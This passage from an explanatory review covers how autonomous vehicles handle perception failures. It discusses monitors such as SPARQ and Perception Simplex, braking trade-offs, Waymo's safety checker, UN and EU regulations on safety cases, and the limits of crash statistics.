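The CARLA tests of the correction covered a left bend, a right bend and a straight road, each with six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios in total. When the controllers received the true values from the simulator, all 54 were safe. When Yolo and LaneNet supplied the values instead, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The other 45, all in fog and rain, ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The correction kept the nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe.

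The rescued drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception, and none took more than 5.2% longer. Completion time doesn't measure discomfort, and in one drive the correction caused a sudden, large steering movement where the bend tightened.

How well the correction worked depended strongly on the steering controller. It rescued all 15 foggy or rainy scenarios with a simple geometric rule, 12 with a version of the Stanley controller, and only 6 with a version of Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point farther along the path.

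On new data, the inferred set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues found moments when the set left out the true state in the logs of all 12 failures, and they attribute the failures to these gaps. This explanation is plausible because the theorem doesn't cover such moments, but it is probably incomplete. If the set leaves out the true state about 9% of the time, most of the rescued drives must have had gaps too. All three steering controllers also relied on the same networks, yet their results ranged from 6 rescues to 15, so how a controller reacts to a wrong set seems to matter as well.

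The researchers chose the bad weather to make perception fail, so 73% is not a rate for ordinary driving. The experiment shows that a car can avoid many crashes by acting on its uncertainty, with little added time. It doesn't prove the corrected car safe, because a proof would require the inferred set to contain the true state every time.

### Alarms for dangerous errors only

Many perception errors are harmless, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore consider it impractical to start a fail-safe manoeuvre for every error. Their neural network monitor, SPARQ, estimates whether an error makes the current plan dangerous and, if so, proposes another plan.

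To train the monitor, the researchers deleted a road user from recorded traffic scenes and let a planner choose a path. They then put the road user back and scored the path, giving the most weight to avoiding collisions. On new scenes from Las Vegas, SPARQ was correct about 90% of the time and could check 42 plans a second. It raised a false alarm for 8.1% of safe plans and missed 8.5% of dangerous ones.

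Whether these rates are good enough depends on how rare dangerous plans are. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous and the rates stay the same, SPARQ would raise nearly 90 false alarms for every real one. SPARQ also relies on a separate monitor to report roughly where perception may have missed something. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes such a monitor, which checks the list of detected objects for omissions. They report that it rarely raises false alarms.

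### A simple detector beside the network

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a non-learned lidar algorithm to look for obstacles that the learned perception missed. A rotating lidar sends out beams one above another, and the algorithm calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring readings, which is zero on flat ground and 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm reports an obstacle.

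The algorithm provably detects every upright obstacle that is tall enough for two neighbouring beams to hit it. When both beams hit a vertical surface, the slope has to rise from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more. The algorithm doesn't have to classify the obstacle for the car to avoid it.

If the lidar detects an obstacle that the main software hasn't reported and the car could hit it, the safety layer brakes. The car can always stop in time for a stationary obstacle if its speed stays below

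v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking rate, L is the delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In the researchers' simulation, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. This corresponds to a stopping distance of only 21 metres, although the lidar's range is 100 metres, because at longer distances the beams are too far apart to guarantee detection of the back of a car. With the braking rate of 6 m/s² and the 0.5-second delay from the car-following example, the limit falls to 13.2 m/s (48 km/h).

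Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found all of them. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two objects. This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, though many of the obstacles are the same vehicles in successive images.

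In a simulator, they then hid a stationary vehicle from the main driving software. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully from the start, which is the best that braking can achieve.

The guarantee requires the laser light to return from the first solid object it meets. Very shiny or dark surfaces can break this condition, as in the racing-car study. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so dense fog would reduce a range of 100 metres to 1 metre. The algorithm needs a reading from the ground in front of each obstacle, but the lowest beam in their simulation meets the ground 3.9 metres away, so there would be no guarantee in dense fog. The proof also doesn't cover obstacles moving towards the car's path or the later steps that group the readings into objects.

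A backup detector corrects only missed detections. It might not have prevented the crash in Tempe or the one with the utility pole in Phoenix, because the main software had detected both the woman and the pole.

### Is stopping always safe?

Bansal and colleagues' safety layer can only brake. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the main software misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the main software detects the deer, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the car then hits it, because hitting a deer may be better than causing a crash with other vehicles, and the safety layer can't determine which outcome is worse.

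Traffic behind the car can also make sudden braking dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that doesn't exist. A driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s². The car behind hits the ego vehicle while travelling 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster. The driver behind was following too closely, so the ego vehicle may still count as legally safe. If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s² and the driver behind had still braked at 6 m/s², the gap would never have fallen below 13 metres.

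When perception is uncertain, a car could therefore brake gently at first while it checks the obstacle with another sensor. But if the obstacle is real, braking at 3 m/s² for one second before braking fully lengthens the stopping distance from 33 metres to 43.

False alarms also make a car less useful. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) rates monitors by how much they improve safety, how much danger remains and how much they reduce availability (how often the system can keep working). It counts every unnecessary intervention as a loss of availability. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most run-time filters are designed to prevent collisions and keep the car on the road, and don't consider whether it can still complete its trip.

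A car that stops in a motorway lane in dense fog becomes an obstacle, but to reach the hard shoulder safely it must first detect that the shoulder is free. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a car that detects a perception failure may not have enough time to plan a new safe path with the information it has left.

A fail-safe trajectory removes the need to plan in a hurry, but the car verified it with earlier perception data, which may have been wrong.

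## Are such proofs used in cars on the road, and do regulators ask for them?

Companies that build self-driving cars use ideas from these proofs, mostly to limit what the planning software may do. Regulators don't require a formal proof. The newest international rules instead require a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough.

### From theorem to product

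In 2019 Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, introduced Safety Force Field, a rule similar to Mobileye's earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Both rules limit what a planner may do, given a list of nearby road users. The theorem behind such a rule applies to a product only if the code implements the rule correctly and perception supplies the gaps and speeds the rule needs. A company can therefore truthfully say that its car follows a proved rule even if it has proved nothing about the car's code or perception.

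Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current software. One part of a large neural network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, together with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself. A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Another part, the decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

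A separate layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Pek and colleagues tested a similar safety layer on recorded city traffic, and they provided a theorem and a list of assumptions. Waymo gives neither in these two documents. It also calls its layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A limit on braking distance is easy to verify, but any learned part of the layer needs its own evidence.

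Waymo writes that safety should be "proven, not just promised". The evidence it describes is simulation, automated reviews of recorded drives, and the fleet's crash record. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) gives the company's criteria for deciding when the system is safe enough to deploy. All of this is relevant evidence, but it isn't proof in the control-theory sense.

Research on formal methods has also rarely dealt with learned components. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found 181 papers on formal methods for robots and vehicles from 2007 to 2024. Only 31 applied a formal method to a system with a learned component, and no year had more than six. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search terms included "model checking" and "theorem proving" but not "reachability" or "barrier function".

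### When one network does everything

The loop equation separates perception, h, from the controller, g. An end-to-end driving model replaces both with a single network N that turns camera images directly into steering and braking:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(image)).

The network may well represent the distance to the car ahead internally, but it doesn't output it, so there is no estimate to which a 2-metre error limit or a perception contract could apply. A barrier function can still define which commands are safe in each state. In the car-following example, with both cars at 20 m/s and a gap of 18.3 metres, it requires the car to brake at 3 m/s² or more. But to check the network's command against this limit, the car needs to get the gap and both speeds from a source other than the network.

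Tesla has described its "Full Self-Driving" software as end-to-end since 2024. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that competitors' growing reliance on such systems adds risk, because even the best AI models hallucinate (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but regulators have similar concerns. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group on automated driving examine end-to-end systems, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan acknowledges that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, since they depend less on detailed maps. It is concerned that nobody can see how they reach a decision, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

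One remedy is to train the whole network end to end but have it output objects and lanes as an intermediate step, as Waymo does. A checker can then compare the trajectory with those objects. But the trajectory also depends on the embeddings, because the decoder receives those as well. Even a perfectly accurate list of objects therefore doesn't guarantee a safe trajectory, so any proof has to rely on the checker.

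The checker also needs correct information. Lin and colleagues used reachability analysis to check a language model's driving decisions, but they assume that the predicted positions of all obstacles are given. If the planner and the checker use the same list of objects, neither can account for a pedestrian missing from it. A checker with its own perception, like the lidar algorithm in *Perception Simplex*, can detect some of what the planner misses.

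As with using several sensors, the benefit depends on how often the planner's and the checker's perception fail at the same time, for instance in dense fog. The checker also needs a fail-safe trajectory ready before the network makes a mistake.

### What a safety case contains

According to *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. A Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

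Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that the safety case must consist of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. The rules rely more on this review, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Gardner adds that no single validation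 method is enough.

A formal proof can be part of such a case. For example, a manufacturer could claim that its car never hits a braking car ahead, and use the theorem about safe gaps to argue for it. The evidence would include the proof, brake tests, measured reaction times and data on perception errors. An assessor could check the proof by computer, but the perception data would be much harder to judge, for the same reasons that perception contracts and statistical bounds are hard to establish. Manufacturers may also argue in other ways, since the draft guidance on the "competent and careful" standard doesn't presume that any one approach is better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

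The rules are still incomplete. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in October 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

Four industry standards help companies build such arguments. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working detector that misses a pedestrian, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should include. IEEE 2846 is the most closely related to the proofs, because it lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a formal safety model needs, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. None of these standards requires a formal proof.

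### European formulas and American guidance

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains formulas much like those in the proofs. One applies when another vehicle cuts in. If the automated car is closing on it at a relative speed v, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

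v/2β + ρ + τ/2.

Here β is the car's braking rate (6 m/s² if everyone on board is seated and belted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it may take to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. At a relative speed of 50 km/h this gives 1.41 seconds, or a gap of just under 20 metres. A car with the half-second delay of the car-following example would need 1.81 seconds, so it would fail the requirement. The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

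Although the formula covers every relative speed, the authority doesn't ask for a proof that the car always satisfies it. The manufacturer submits a safety concept supported by hazard analyses and test results. The authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the company has put it into practice, then tests selected scenarios on a track and in traffic.

The regulation also requires the car to recognise the limits of its operational design domain, including rain, fog and light levels, and to stop safely when it reaches them. A proof that holds only under certain conditions depends on this ability. After a collision, the car may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator have confirmed that it is safe. This rule is aimed at the kind of mistake the Cruise car made in San Francisco.

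The regulation suggests an indicative target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. That is almost three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. No company can do this before it launches a product, so manufacturers have to rely on indirect evidence. They may also choose a different measure if they can justify it.

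The EU's requirements for automated parking are stricter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that parks itself, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with anything in its path in the direction of travel. The manufacturer must specify the smallest road user that the car can detect and react to, which amounts to a partial specification for perception. Testers then place an object of that size in several positions, such as behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. The amendment is also a step towards allowing unlimited sales of these cars, whereas the EU's small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year.

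American federal rules require less. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is considering a chapter on safety cases, among other topics. The public can comment until July 2027. The United States also takes part in the UN agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, but it can decline to adopt the text if it gives its reasons in writing (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Federal agencies have spent 2026 reducing the burden of existing vehicle rules, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

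### The case for counting crashes

Crash statistics have a great advantage over all the proofs because they include the effects of perception errors. If a camera misses a pedestrian and the car hits them, the crash is in the data even if no one had modeled that error.

Waymo's fleet has a strong safety record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, some of whom work for Waymo. In the first, Waymo's cars drove 7.1 million miles without a driver and had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, which is close to the first study's result, although the fleet has since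 expanded to more cities.

Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with recent models that have modern driver assistance.

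The precision of such figures depends on the number of crashes more than on the number of miles. Suppose a fleet has 5 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 25. The reduction is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 94%. With 50 crashes instead of an expected 250, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. (Both intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.)

Deaths are so rare that even the largest fleet's death rate can be estimated only imprecisely. Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three in 271.3 million miles. If a fleet had one death over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence, well above the human rate.

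Rare situations cause a similar difficulty. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times in Waymo's record. Even if the cars had handled all 27 correctly, they might still fail in up to about 10% of such cases, and those failures would barely change the overall crash rate. The freeway construction zones that led to Waymo's recalls in 2026 are far more common, yet the company's average injury rate remained low.

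A new software version starts with no safety record of its own. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. Human drivers would cause about 0.18 deaths over a month's mileage. A new version five times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 40% chance of causing no deaths in its first month on the whole fleet. Injuries would reveal the higher risk sooner, but only after people had been hurt.

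Near misses accumulate faster than injuries, and the European Commission has proposed indicators based on them for safety cases and for monitoring after launch. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in a test on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given one crash and one normal drive, this measure would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. However, a driverless car measures that distance with its own perception. If it never detects the vehicle ahead, it records no distance, and the near miss is missing from its data.
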